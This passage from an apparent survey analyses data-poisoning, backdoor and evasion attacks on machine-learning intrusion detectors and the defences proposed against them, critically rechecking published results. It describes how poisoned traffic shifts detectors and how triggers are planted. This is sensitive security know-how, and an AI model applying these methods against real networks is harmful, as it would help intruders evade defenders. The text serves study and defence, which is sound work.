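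### Poison chosen to move the detector

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, attacked a detector for the 12-site Abilene research network. The detector used PCA to find the four directions in which traffic volumes varied most, and raised an alarm when too much of the traffic lay outside them. The detector was therefore close to a linear autoencoder with a four-number code.

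In the week before a planned flood of one route through the network, the attacker sent extra traffic of varying volume along that route. Principal component analysis (PCA) models normal traffic by the directions in which it varies most, so the extra traffic shifted the model towards that route, and more of the later flood counted as normal. Adding 10% to the traffic on the affected links raised the share of missed floods from 4% to 24%.

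*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) describes a slower version of the attack that was even more effective, against a detector that retrains every week after removing the traffic it has flagged. The attacker increases the extra traffic gradually, so that each week's model accepts enough of it to shift the next week's model. In the 2008 experiments, growth of 5% a week for three weeks let half of the floods through.

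As a safeguard, Mirsky and colleagues suggest that Kitsune score each packet first and train only on those with low scores. Once the model has learned something about normal traffic, this would keep out an obvious attack, but it would still admit packets chosen, by the same tactic, to score just below the limit.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how much an attacker can gain from such packets against a very simple detector. The detector stores the average of its training points (the centroid) and accepts anything within a distance *r* of it. The most effective poisoning point lies on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the attack the attacker wants to hide. Each accepted point moves the centroid a little closer to that attack.

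If the detector always gives a new point the weight 1/*n*, each poisoned point moves the centroid by *r*/*n*, and the number of points the attacker needs grows in proportion to the distance. If the detector keeps every past point, each new point has less weight than the one before, and the number needed grows exponentially with the distance. To move the centroid by 5*r* when *n* starts at 1,000, the attacker needs 5,000 points in the first case and about 147,000 in the second. But a detector that keeps every past point also adapts slowly when legitimate traffic changes.

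These figures assume that the attacker supplies all of the new data. Legitimate traffic pulls the centroid back, and Kloft and Laskov proved that capping the attacker's share of the traffic can strictly limit the damage. In the fixed-weight version, if a share ν of the traffic is poison, the centroid's displacement levels off at about ν/(1 − ν) times *r*. An attacker with 10% of the traffic could therefore move the centroid by only about 0.11*r*, however long the attack lasted. The proof covers a centroid and not a deep network, but it suggests that retraining on traffic from many senders is safer than retraining on traffic that one sender can dominate.

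### What it takes to poison a classifier

A supervised detector can also learn from an unnoticed attack, since an organisation may label all its regular traffic benign. However, correctly labelled examples of the same attack provide a counterweight. If identical flows appear *m* times with the label "malicious" and *b* times with the label "benign", the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the classifier predicts:

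p = m / (m + b)

With 1,000 correct labels and 100 wrong ones, *p* is 0.91, and the detector still raises an alarm. The wrong labels would have to outnumber the correct ones to bring *p* below 0.5. An anomaly detector has no correct attack labels to offset the contamination. A classifier has none either for an attack that is missing from its malicious examples, so its advantage against accidental contamination is limited to attacks that somebody has already labelled.

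An adversary can plant a backdoor by training the classifier to associate a rare feature value, the trigger, with benign traffic. Because almost no malicious examples have that value, a few poisoned flows may be enough. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in a deep classifier by poisoning 0.001% of its training data from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, or about 130 flows if they used the whole dataset. Performance on unaltered traffic hardly changed, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoors. Timing features, such as the total time between packets, were the most effective triggers, while packet rates needed considerably more poisoned data.

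The poisoned flows need a benign label, but the attacker may not have to change any labels. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* notes that attackers usually cannot reach an existing training database but may be able to supply new data. They could send harmless traffic that contains the trigger and let the organisation correctly label it as benign. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) studied this kind of "clean-label" poisoning in intrusion detectors that retrain on new data.

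Poison made up 0.001% of the training data in Spelter and colleagues' backdoor experiment, compared with 1% in the experiment that hid the botnet from the autoencoder. But a backdoor takes planning, and the intruder must give every later malicious flow the trigger's value, whereas the botnet traffic passed the autoencoder unaltered.

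## Experiments on semi-supervised detectors

A semi-supervised detector is trained on traffic that is mostly unlabelled, with correct labels for some malicious flows. Once trained, it classifies traffic as a supervised detector does, and an attacker can evade it in the same ways. Its particular weakness is in training, because the labels it guesses for unlabelled traffic affect what it learns next.

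Developers accept this risk because labelling is expensive and traffic keeps changing. *INSOMNIA* describes a detector that continuously updates its model using estimated labels. NetSight, from *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Evolving Network Environments* (2025), assigns pseudo-labels to incoming traffic by voting, and *ACORN-IDS* (2026) derives pseudo-labels by clustering an unlabelled stream. Anyone who can send traffic into a network that uses such a detector may be able to influence its training.

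### How a wrong pseudo-label spreads

Adding copies of a malicious flow to the unlabelled pool could backfire on an attacker who wants that flow to pass as benign. If the model has already learned from similar labelled attacks, it will probably pseudo-label the copies "malicious" and become more confident in that label.

Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, solved this problem for image classifiers with a series of samples that change gradually from one class to another:

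x_α = (1 − α) x′ + α x*

Here *x′* is a correctly labelled example of the class the attacker wants, *x** is the sample to be misclassified, and α rises from 0 to 1. For an intrusion detector, *x′* would be a benign flow and *x** a malicious one. The attacker adds the whole series of samples to the unlabelled data.

The invented numbers below illustrate how the wrong label could spread. Each is the predicted probability that a flow is malicious, and the model pseudo-labels a flow "benign" when that probability is 0.05 or less.

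| Stage of training | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 (the attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| After training on two flows as benign | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| After training on three | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| After training on four | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

At first, only the first two flows get a pseudo-label. Training on them lowers the scores of their neighbours, because a neural network usually gives similar outputs for similar inputs. Many semi-supervised methods strengthen this effect by penalising the model when its predictions differ between slightly altered copies of a sample. The third flow's score then falls below 0.05, the model trains on that flow too, and the process continues until it reaches the attack.

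Carlini checked this explanation by recording a model's predictions after each pass through the training data. The model learned the first image in the series after about ten passes, and the wrong label reached the target image around the eightieth. In some failed attempts, the label spread most of the way to the target and then stopped.

Pseudo-labels can also go wrong without an attacker. *ADAPT* (2025), a study of malware detection, calls this "self-poisoning" and treats it as a common problem with pseudo-labeling.

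### What the image experiments found

Carlini poisoned unlabelled training data to try to make a model give a chosen image a chosen wrong label. He tested the attack against the three most accurate semi-supervised methods on three image datasets. It succeeded in 67% of attempts when poisoned images made up 0.1% of the unlabelled data, and in 91% when they made up 0.5%. Each figure comes from 64 attempts. The poisoned models were as accurate on other images as the unpoisoned ones.

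He contrasts the 0.1% with an earlier attack on supervised learning that used only correctly labelled images and needed to poison 1% of the labelled data. This compares only two attacks, and a better attack on supervised learning might need less. For example, Spelter and colleagues' backdoor in a supervised intrusion detector needed only 0.001%, although a backdoor has a different aim.

The more accurate semi-supervised methods were also easier to poison. With 0.2% poisoning, the attack succeeded over 80% of the time against the three newest methods, but rarely against four older ones whose accuracy was about 60%. Carlini then made the newer methods less accurate by using smaller models and less training, and again found a clear relationship between accuracy and vulnerability. He attributes this to better methods extracting more information from unlabelled data, including the attacker's.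 He acknowledges that he might have tuned the attack to the newer methods, but thinks this unlikely because the attack is so simple.

Extra labels made some methods more resistant to the attack. On one dataset, the attack on MixMatch succeeded in five of eight attempts with 40 labelled images and in one of eight with 4,000. Against FixMatch, the most accurate method, it succeeded in seven of eight attempts with either number of labels.

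Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, planted backdoors instead. They took images from the class they wanted the model to predict, added a faint grid, and put them in the unlabelled data. The model first gave these images the correct pseudo-label based on their content. As training continued, it learned to associate that label with the grid, which is a much simpler pattern. The trained model then often gave the same label to images of other classes when they had the grid on them.

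The poisoned images usually made up 0.2% of the training data. In 14 of 18 combinations of dataset and training method, the model misclassified more than 80% of test images that contained the grid. In the other four, it misclassified 50% to 57%. Adding much more poison made the attack less effective, apparently because some of the poisoned images received other pseudo-labels. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) likewise reports that simple attacks work very well when they influence the labels the model predicts for the poisoned samples.

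Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that poisoning is a much worse problem for semi-supervised learning than for supervised learning. But when they tried their attack on supervised models too, the results did not show that semi-supervised models are more susceptible to the same poison. The table gives the share of triggered CIFAR-10 images that were misclassified. "Strong augmentation" means training on heavily altered copies of each image, with parts covered or colours changed.

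| Training method | Faint grid | Narcissus trigger | Small squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 99.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Supervised, strong augmentation | 88.9% | 99.5% | 0% |
| MixMatch (semi-supervised) | 96.8% | 0% | 15.3% |
| FixMatch (semi-supervised) | 88.1% | 0% | 10.1% |

(The small squares made up 5% of the supervised models' training data. All the other figures are for 0.2%.)

The grid worked about as well on supervised models as on semi-supervised ones. Narcissus, an earlier attack, uses a noise-like pattern calculated to look typical of the target class. It almost always succeeded against supervised models, whose poisoned images came with the right label. It never succeeded against the semi-supervised models, because the altered images didn't get the pseudo-label the attacker needed. Pseudo-labelling therefore gives attackers an opportunity but can also make an attack fail.

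The stronger argument is that attackers have easier access to unlabelled data, because people usually inspect images that they label but don't need to inspect unlabelled ones. This difference may be smaller for intrusion detectors, because an organisation training a classifier may label all its regular traffic as benign without looking at individual flows.

### What may not carry over to network traffic

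A blend of two flows may not correspond to any possible traffic, whereas a blend of two images is always another image, even if it looks odd. Halfway between 10 packets and 1,000 is 505, which is a valid count, but there is nothing halfway between TCP and UDP. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) similarly notes that dependencies between features make it particularly difficult to turn a backdoor trigger into real traffic.

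An attacker might get around this by creating the intermediate flows directly. To hide a flood of web requests, for instance, the attacker could start at an ordinary rate and raise it in small steps. Every flow would be real, but the attacker would have to guess how small the steps need to be. Low poisoning rates may also be enough with traffic. In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023) designed backdoor triggers for an attacker who cannot choose the labels and found them effective even at very low rates, though they did not test pseudo-labels.

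Data augmentation may also affect how well these attacks work. Shejwalkar and colleagues needed a repeating grid as their trigger because augmentation in semi-supervised image methods often covers part of each training image, which can hide a small trigger. *ADAPT* notes that augmentation is uncommon in malware detection. If an intrusion detector uses little augmentation, a small trigger could survive more easily, but a wrong pseudo-label might also spread less from one flow to another.

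The number of classes also matters. When Carlini assumed that the attacker knew none of the training data, a poisoned series in a ten-class task usually got a label that matched neither end. A detector with only "benign" and "malicious" classes could give the entire series either label. If the label were "malicious", the attack would fail, and benign flows like the one at the start of the series might set off false alarms.

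His attack also targeted a single image. An intrusion may produce thousands of flows that differ in length and timing, and hiding one is of little use unless the detector also mislabels the rest. A backdoor suits an intruder better because the intruder can put the same trigger in every flow.

Carlini's best defence might be harder to use on traffic. During training, it looks for unlabelled samples whose predictions change shortly after those of a few others, as happens when a label spreads along a series of samples. It perfectly separated poisoned images from clean ones when the attack had worked. The clean images it came closest to rejecting were near-duplicates of each other. These are rare in photo collections but common in traffic from devices such as surveillance cameras, so the defence might wrongly flag many clean traffic samples.

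### A backdoor in a packet header

Direct evidence on semi-supervised intrusion detectors consists mainly of a few tests in two papers, neither of which reports how an autoencoder performed after the same poisoning.

The older study, *Semi-WTC* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), uses a detector that learns from labelled flows, guesses labels for the unlabelled ones, trains on those guesses, and repeats the cycle until it stops improving. It classifies each flow as benign or as a particular type of attack. It keeps low-confidence guesses, which FixMatch discards, so every unlabelled flow affects the training. In the version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 used for the main tests, 192 training flows had labels and 18,994 did not.

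The backdoor used the time-to-live (TTL) field in the packet header, a counter that each router reduces by one. Packets in the same flow normally arrive with the same TTL, and fewer than one in a thousand normal flows in this dataset break that pattern. Li and colleagues changed the first packet's TTL by one. A real attacker could easily do this without affecting the payload, so it is a more realistic trigger than most edits to flow features.

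They compared Semi-WTC with two detectors based on clustering, ACID and a semi-supervised version of FARE:

| Detector | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, poisoned | F1 score, clean | F1 score, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-WTC | 97.7% | 93.1% | 97.4% | 91.2% |
| ACID | 92.6% | 89.9% | 91.9% | 87.1% |
| FARE | 90.2% | 88.1% | 89.5% | 82.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that their repeated training cycle makes Semi-WTC more robust to poisoning. After poisoning, Semi-WTC was still the most accurate of the three detectors, but it lost the most accuracy, and its error rate almost tripled, from 2.3% to 6.9%. FARE's error rate rose only from 9.8% to 11.9%, though its F1 score fell further than Semi-WTC's. The accuracy results fit Carlini's finding that better methods are easier to poison, but three detectors are too few to confirm it.

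The experiment is also a poor test of a backdoor. Li and colleagues report only overall accuracy and F1 scores, which do not show how often a malicious flow with the altered TTL would pass as benign. They also do not give the share of poisoned flows or say which classes contained the trigger. If the trigger appeared equally often in malicious and benign flows, nothing in the training data would have linked it to benign traffic.

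Errors in the few available labels can also reduce a detector's accuracy. Li and colleagues took 223 labelled flows from NSL-KDD and swapped the labels of a tenth of them with those of another tenth. Semi-WTC's accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for ACID and 0.1 for FARE. This result gives little support to Li and colleagues' suggestion that pseudo-labels could help correct wrong labels.

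### Three checks on unlabelled traffic

The other paper is the 2026 study by Chattopadhyay and colleagues. Their detector, RSST-NIDS, scores overlapping windows of 20 flows and applies three checks to each unlabelled window:

- The model must be at least 95% confident in its prediction.
- The prediction must differ by no more than 0.05 from that of a "teacher", a copy of the model whose weights are a running average of past weights and so change more slowly.
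- Predictions for the window and the two on either side of it must have a variance of no more than 0.01.

The idea is that benign traffic tends to be stable over time, while attacks cause irregularities. A poisoned window that suddenly changes the model's prediction would fail the second check, because the teacher's prediction would not yet have changed to match. An isolated burst would fail the third check.

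The published algorithm applies all three checks only to the part of the loss that encourages the model to represent neighbouring windows similarly. It assigns pseudo-labels based on confidence alone. Elsewhere, Chattopadhyay and colleagues write that the model excludes samples that fail the confidence or agreement criteria, so their code may be stricter. If the code follows the published algorithm, a poisoned window could fail the second and third checks and still receive a wrong pseudo-label.

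They call the windows that pass "benign-consistent", but the confidence check as printed also accepts windows that the model is sure are malicious. A long, steady flood could pass all three checks. They report that fewer than 6% of malicious windows pass under normal conditions, so their program may also check that the prediction is benign. Most of those that passed came from slow attacks that resembled benign traffic.

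To test poisoning, they adjusted simple statistics of malicious flows, such as duration and packet count, to match benign traffic, then added the flows to the unlabelled data. The table includes the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well the detector's decisions agree with the true labels. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for random guessing.

| Poisoned share of unlabelled data | Windows that passed the checks | MCC | AUROC |
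|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42% | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| 10% | 31% | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| 15% | 22% | 0.54 | 0.93 |

Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe this performance as stable and say that the other semi-supervised methods "degrade rapidly". They give no poisoning results for those methods, so no published evidence supports the comparison. Such results would have been useful because one of their baselines works like FixMatch, which Carlini found especially easy to poison. They also give no results for the supervised networks or the autoencoder after poisoning.

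A version of RSST-NIDS that ignored the unlabelled data, so that poisoning this data could not have affected it, had an AUROC of 0.938. The full RSST-NIDS still did better than this version with 10% poisoning but slightly worse with 15%, at which point the unlabelled traffic no longer helped.

The MCC figures raise a further problem. RSST-NIDS had an accuracy of 96.3% on clean test data from CIC-IDS2017, where 18.2% of the windows were malicious, which implies an MCC of roughly 0.87 to 0.89. If the poisoning results come from the same test, 5% poisoning reduced the MCC to 0.61 while leaving the AUROC almost unchanged. A detector with as many missed attacks as false alarms would then catch about 68% of malicious windows instead of 90%, so its performance would not be stable. The columns may instead come from different tests, since 0.61 is also the MCC that RSST-NIDS achieved on CSE-CIC-IDS2018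 without poisoning.

The falling share of windows that passed is not clear evidence of a good filter either. If the checks had rejected every poisoned window and kept accepting the same proportion of the rest, the share would have fallen from 42% to about 38% as poisoning rose from 5% to 15%. It fell to 22%, so the checks must also have rejected many unpoisoned windows. An attacker could therefore deprive the model of useful training data even if no poisoned window passed the checks.

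The poison was fairly simple, since the added flows resembled benign traffic in a few statistics but did not form a gradual series like Carlini's. A gradual series might be a harder test for RSST-NIDS, because small changes give the teacher time to catch up and keep neighbouring predictions similar. Chattopadhyay and colleagues accept that an attacker could adapt in this way and do not claim worst-case robustness.

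### Evasion after training

Both papers also include evasion tests. Li and colleagues used the saliency-map attack with knowledge of the model's parameters. Semi-WTC's accuracy fell from 97.7% to 84.8%, ACID's from 92.6% to 71.3%, and FARE's from 90.2% to 78.7%. A supervised neural network reached 76.0% under attack, but Li and colleagues do not give its accuracy before the attack, so the test cannot show whether learning from unlabelled traffic made Semi-WTC harder to evade. As in Raj and colleagues' tests, mistaking one type of attack for another also lowers accuracy.

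Chattopadhyay and colleagues blended malicious and benign flows at detection time:

x_adv = α x_attack + (1 − α) x_benign

They varied α from 0.6 to 0.8 and discarded blends that broke basic rules for flow records. They report that attacks on the supervised networks and on one kind of semi-supervised baseline became more successful as α rose, while the AUROC of RSST-NIDS fell by less than 4% at α = 0.8.

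That trend is the opposite of what the formula predicts. If an attack flow has 1,000 packets and a benign one has 100, the blend has 640 packets at α = 0.6 and 820 at α = 0.8. The higher value keeps the blend closer to the original attack, which should make it easier to detect. The printed formula may have the two weights swapped. In that case, a blend at α = 0.8 would be four-fifths benign and might no longer work as an attack. If the formula is correct, the reported loss of less than 4% comes from the blend that changed the attack least. Success rates for the baselines might settle the question, but the paper doesn't give them.

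They also tuned the blending on a substitute model and report that the benign-consistency checks rejected most of the resulting flows, because the model's outputs for them differed from its teacher's. But those checks select training windows, and the paper states that the teacher plays no part in detection. As described, the checks could not stop an altered flow from passing a trained detector. Any resistance to evasion would have to come from what the model learned during training.

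## Experiments with defences, and which learners they suit

Most published defences assume that the detector is a classifier. They retrain it on altered flows with correct labels, or compare its verdict with that of another model that has learned both classes. An autoencoder trained only on benign traffic has no such labels and no second class. What a defence needs therefore limits which detectors can use it:

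| Defence | What it needs | Learners that can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Labels and altered examples | Supervised; semi-supervised, on labelled flows |
| Hiding part of the input | Benign traffic | Unsupervised |
| Adjusting an autoencoder's code | Benign traffic | Unsupervised |
| Add-on detector of altered flows | Labels and altered examples | Supervised and semi-supervised |
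| Multi-stage defence | Labels and examples of several kinds of attack | Supervised and semi-supervised |
| Noise that misleads probing | Records of normal traffic and of the detector's workload | Any |
| Removing easily manipulated features | Malicious traffic for a simulated attack | Any |

A defence also needs testing against an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and designs the attack to evade both it and the detector. Otherwise, a defence may stop attacks designed for the undefended detector but fail when the attacker makes a small change to the method. TIKI-TAKA's query detector and the detectors Bunzel and Siwakoti aimed at PANDA both lack such a test.

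### Training on altered flows

Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, write the aim of adversarial training as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

θ is the model's weights, E is the average over the training flows, and no feature may change by more than ε. The inner maximisation is the attack, a search for the change that most increases the loss on each flow. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered flows. Training alternates between the two. Since the attack finds only an approximate maximum, a better attack may still succeed against the trained model.

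The earlier example with two features shows what this can achieve. The classifier raised an alarm when *x₁* + *x₂* exceeded 1, and the attack was at (0.9, 0.3). The busiest benign flow was at (0.5, 0.5). If each feature can change by 0.1, the attack's sum can fall from 1.2 to 1.0 and the benign flow's sum can rise from 1.0 to 1.2, so no cut-off on the sum separates them. But *x₁* alone stays at or above 0.8 for the attack and at or below 0.6 for benign flows, so retraining would tend to produce a boundary near *x₁* = 0.7.

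Abou Khamis and Matrawy (2020), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Training on Different Types of Neural Networks*, tested the method on three types of network and two datasets, with five features per flow. All six detectors had an accuracy of 96% or 97% before any attack, but five white-box attacks reduced it sharply. The table shows which attacks did the most damage and, where the paper reports it, how far accuracy fell.

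| Network | UNSW-NB15 | NSL-KDD |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Both iterated gradient attacks, DeepFool | The same three, Carlini-Wagner |
| Convolutional | Both iterated gradient attacks (almost 50%) | Projected gradient descent, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner |
| LSTM | DeepFool (almost 85%) | Carlini-Wagner (90%) |

They then retrained the networks, producing one for each combination of network type, dataset and attack, 30 in all. Accuracy under attack improved substantially, though less so on UNSW-NB15 for the convolutional network trained against Carlini-Wagner and for the LSTM trained against either Carlini-Wagner or DeepFool.

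Abou Khamis and Matrawy tested each retrained network only on new examples from the attack it had trained on. They left to future work the case where an intruder chooses a different attack. The attacks also edited features without regard to whether packets could produce the resulting values.

In a broader test, adversarial training did not improve average accuracy. Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, retrained six classifiers, one of them a neural network, on examples from projected gradient descent. They tested the six together on seven attacks using CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Average accuracy was 80.3% with adversarial training and 80.9% without it. Against the attack used in training, accuracy rose only from 95.9% to 96.5%, because the classifiers already resisted that attack well. Against SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs, it fell from 95.7% to 91.4%.

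### Penalising unstable layers

Nasir and colleagues extended adversarial training by measuring how much an alteration disturbs each layer of the network. A layer's vulnerability score is the size of the change in its output divided by the size of its original output. Their method, LARAR, multiplies each score by a learned weight and adds the result to the training loss. It also attaches a small classifier to every hidden layer and adds two loss terms that encourage the network to treat original and altered flows alike.

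They tested it on UNSW-NB15, allowing each feature to change by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The table gives accuracy.

| Training | Unaltered flows | Single-step gradient | Iterated gradient | Examples from a substitute model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 12.5% | 8.9% | 15.3% |
| Adversarial | 94.9% | 27.0% | 28.7% | 38.3% |
| LARAR | 95.0% | 31.5% | 33.2% | 42.5% |

LARAR improved on adversarial training by 4 or 5 percentage points with no loss of accuracy on ordinary traffic, though training took 18% longer. Two in three iterated attacks still succeeded, so neither defence made the detector safe against an attacker who knows its weights.

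The real figure may be worse, because the iterated attack was weak. It started from a random point within the limit and took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.1 from that point. The single-step attack moved every feature by the full 0.3, which probably explains why it did more damage to both defended networks. An iterated attack with larger steps would be a fairer test.

The layer weights also probably do not work as intended. Each weight starts at 1, and training can always reduce the loss by lowering the weight, because the vulnerability score is never negative. The weights ended at about −19.3 and −19.1. With a negative weight, greater vulnerability lowers the loss, which is the opposite of the aim. The final values seem to reflect the length of training, since 20 passes of about 1,030 steps would take a weight from 1 to −19.6 if each step lowered it by roughly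 0.001. The vulnerability scores still fell by 20% and 34% during training, presumably because of the other terms in the loss.

Nasir and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work. This matters less than usual for the retrained network, since a gradient attack on its final weights already reflects the training. It matters more for their proposed alarm, which would flag inputs with high vulnerability scores. The score compares a flow with an altered copy, but a deployed detector receives only one version.

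### Why an autoencoder cannot train the same way

With an autoencoder, the inner maximisation has no malicious flows to disguise, and adding altered attacks to the training traffic would contaminate it. The method can still run on benign flows alone:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of s(x + δ; θ) ]

Adversarial training on benign traffic searches for changes that raise the traffic's score, so it protects against false alarms, but an intruder wants to lower the score of malicious traffic. Training the model to give low scores to everything near a benign flow could help the intruder by widening the range of traffic that passes.

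An unsupervised detector would have to keep giving altered attacks high anomaly scores to resist evasion directly, and training it to do so requires examples of attacks. A detector trained on those examples is no longer unsupervised and may lose its advantage against unlabelled attacks.

A semi-supervised detector can use adversarial training on its few labelled flows. Extending this training to pseudo-labelled traffic is riskier, because if the model has wrongly labelled an attack "benign", it also learns to accept small variations of that attack. Checks on unlabelled traffic, like those in RSST-NIDS, would then matter more.

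### Hiding parts of the input

Hashemi and Keller (2020), in *Enhancing Robustness Against Adversarial Examples in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, designed a defence that needs only benign traffic. Their method, RePO, sets a random 75% of the features to zero and trains an autoencoder to restore the whole input:

L = (1/N) Σ ‖F(xᵢ ⊙ rᵢ) − xᵢ‖²

The mask *rᵢ* is a list of random zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies it with the input feature by feature. The network has to infer each hidden feature from the visible ones, which it can do well only if the flow follows the patterns of benign traffic. In the two-feature example, the ordinary autoencoder's copy of the attack at (0.9, 0.3) was 0.42 away from the original. A model given only *x₂* = 0.3 would restore the attack as (0.3, 0.3), which is 0.6 away, but would still restore benign flows perfectly.

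A random mask sometimes hides the most important features and gives a benign flow a high score. The improved version, RePO+, therefore scores each input under 100 masks, divides the scores into five groups of 20, and adds up the lowest score from each group.

Hashemi and Keller tested it on CIC-IDS2017 with the attack methods that Hashemi and colleagues had used against Kitsune, DAGMM and the BiGAN detector, at the same false positive rate of 10%. The table shows average detection rates under attack.

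| Setting | RePO+ | Earlier detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Packets | 62.1% | Kitsune with a Gaussian mixture: 16.6% |
| Flows | 47.0% | BiGAN detector: 35.7%; DAGMM: 35.2% |

The paper's headline gains of 45% and 12% are in percentage points. The 12-point gain is over DAGMM, and the gain over the BiGAN detector is 11 points. In relative terms, RePO+ caught 3.7 times as much as Kitsune in the packet setting and about a third more than either DAGMM or the BiGAN detector in the flow setting.

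Only part of this gain comes from robustness. In the packet setting, RePO+ had a detection rate of about 64% before the attack and Kitsune about 43%, which accounts for 21 of the 45 points. The attack lowered RePO+'s rate by 2.4 points and Kitsune's by 26.7, so RePO+ lost about 4% of its detections and Kitsune about 62%.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the masks, because RePO+ used 580 values taken from the headers of 20 consecutive packets, whereas Kitsune used its own 115 statistics. Testing an ordinary autoencoder on the same 580 values would have shown how much of the improvement came from the masks. The researchers also altered only the first 25,000 packets of each type of attack, because the calculation was slow.

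False alarms are a bigger problem for an operator. Hashemi and Keller chose a 10% false-alarm rate because the older detectors caught too little at 1%. At 1% in the packet setting, without any adversarial attack, RePO+ caught 34.8% and Kitsune's autoencoders caught 5.7%. They did not test evasion at the 1% rate.

The attacker had a copy of RePO+ with all its parameters, which makes this a harder test than most defences face. But the deployed detector draws different masks, so traffic that passes the copy may not pass the original. An adaptive attacker could run the copy many times on the same traffic and keep only changes whose average score is well below the threshold. Taking the lowest scores might also help such an attacker, who needs only one favourable mask in each group of 20. Without a test against this kind of attack, the result is good evidence that RePO+ resists the existing search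 method, but weaker evidence that randomness itself protects the detector.

### Adjusting the compressed code

Goodge, Hooi and colleagues also sought a defence for autoencoders, noting that many existing ones do not apply to unsupervised anomaly detection. In *Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact* (2020), they present the Approximate Projection Autoencoder, which adds two defences to a general autoencoder. One of them adjusts the compressed code of an input to improve its reconstruction. A simple way to do this is to start with the code *z* from the encoder and follow the gradient:

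z ← z − η ∇_z ‖x − g(z)‖²

Here *g* is the decoder, the half of the network that rebuilds the input, and η is the step size. After enough steps, the copy should be close to the nearest point the decoder can produce. The score then depends less on quirks of the encoder that an attacker could exploit.

Better reconstruction lowers the scores of malicious inputs too, so the method helps only if benign scores fall by more. It also cannot correct a decoder that can produce points far from the benign data, the failure Bouman and Heskes demonstrated. An adaptive attacker could include the adjustment steps in the gradient calculation. Goodge and colleagues used data from a physical plant's testbed, where the anomalies were physical attacks, so their work is only indirect evidence about network traffic.

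### Detecting the alteration

Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged and places a second detector in front of it to reject altered flows. *MANDA*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues, combines two tests. The manifold test uses labelled and unlabelled data to estimate which class an input lies closest to, and treats disagreement with the classifier as a sign of an attack. The boundary test repeatedly adds small random noise to the input and measures how much the classifier's output varies, because many attacks stop just after crossing the decision boundary. A logistic regression model, trained on clean and altered examples, combines the results.

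The tests of MANDA used a small neural network that separated denial-of-service records from normal ones in NSL-KDD. The attacks could change each editable feature by up to 5% of its range. The table shows the share of altered flows caught when 5% of clean flows set off a false alarm.

| Test | Single-step gradient | Iterated gradient | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | 94.0% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
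| Boundary | 17.3% | 27.9% | 71.0% |
| MANDA (both) | 92.9% | 98.0% | 95.9% |

The paper's introduction gives 98.41% as MANDA's detection rate against Carlini-Wagner, but in the results that figure is the manifold test's rate against the iterated attack. In all three cases the manifold test did better alone than combined with the boundary test, which therefore added nothing at this false positive rate.

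A false positive rate of 5% is also high for an add-on. On a network with a million clean flows a day, it would add 50,000 alarms to those the classifier already raises.

Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything about the classifier and nothing about MANDA. An attacker who knew about MANDA could defeat its boundary test by moving the flow further past the classifier's decision boundary, as Biggio and colleagues recommend for other reasons. To pass the manifold test, the attacker would have to make the flow resemble benign traffic. Wang and colleagues reply that such a flow would no longer be an attack, but Han and colleagues' slowed port scan evaded Kitsune and still found every open port. MANDA's detection rates therefore apply to small, careless alterations, and probably overstate its value against attacks that imitate benign traffic.

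The manifold test needs labelled examples of both classes, so an anomaly detector cannot use it. In effect, the test gives a classifier a measure of how closely traffic resembles known data, which an anomaly detector already has.

### Combining several warning signs

AMDS, the multi-stage defence that Olukola and Rahimi built around their six classifiers, goes further in this direction. Its suspicion score combines three signals:

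score = αH + βD + γA

*H* is the uncertainty of the combined prediction, *D* is the disagreement among the classifiers, and *A* is a simple anomaly score, the flow's distance from the average of benign traffic. AMDS uses *A* to estimate the type of attack, then sets the weights α, β and γ and the weight of each classifier's vote. It learns all these weights from examples of the attacks.

The table gives accuracy on CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

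| Traffic | Undefended classifiers | Adversarial training | AMDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.3% | 99.3% | 96.3% |
| Five gradient-type attacks (average) | 92.5% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Random noise | 54.5% | 53.4% | 83.8% |
| Constant shift | 49.1% | 48.9% | 55.2% |

AMDS made the detector slightly worse on ordinary traffic and on gradient-type attacks. Its whole advantage comes from the last two rows, where the attacks add small random noise to the features or shift them all by a fixed fraction of their spread, without searching for a way past the detector. AMDS scored 52.7% on UNSW-NB15, and the undefended classifiers scored 52.9%.

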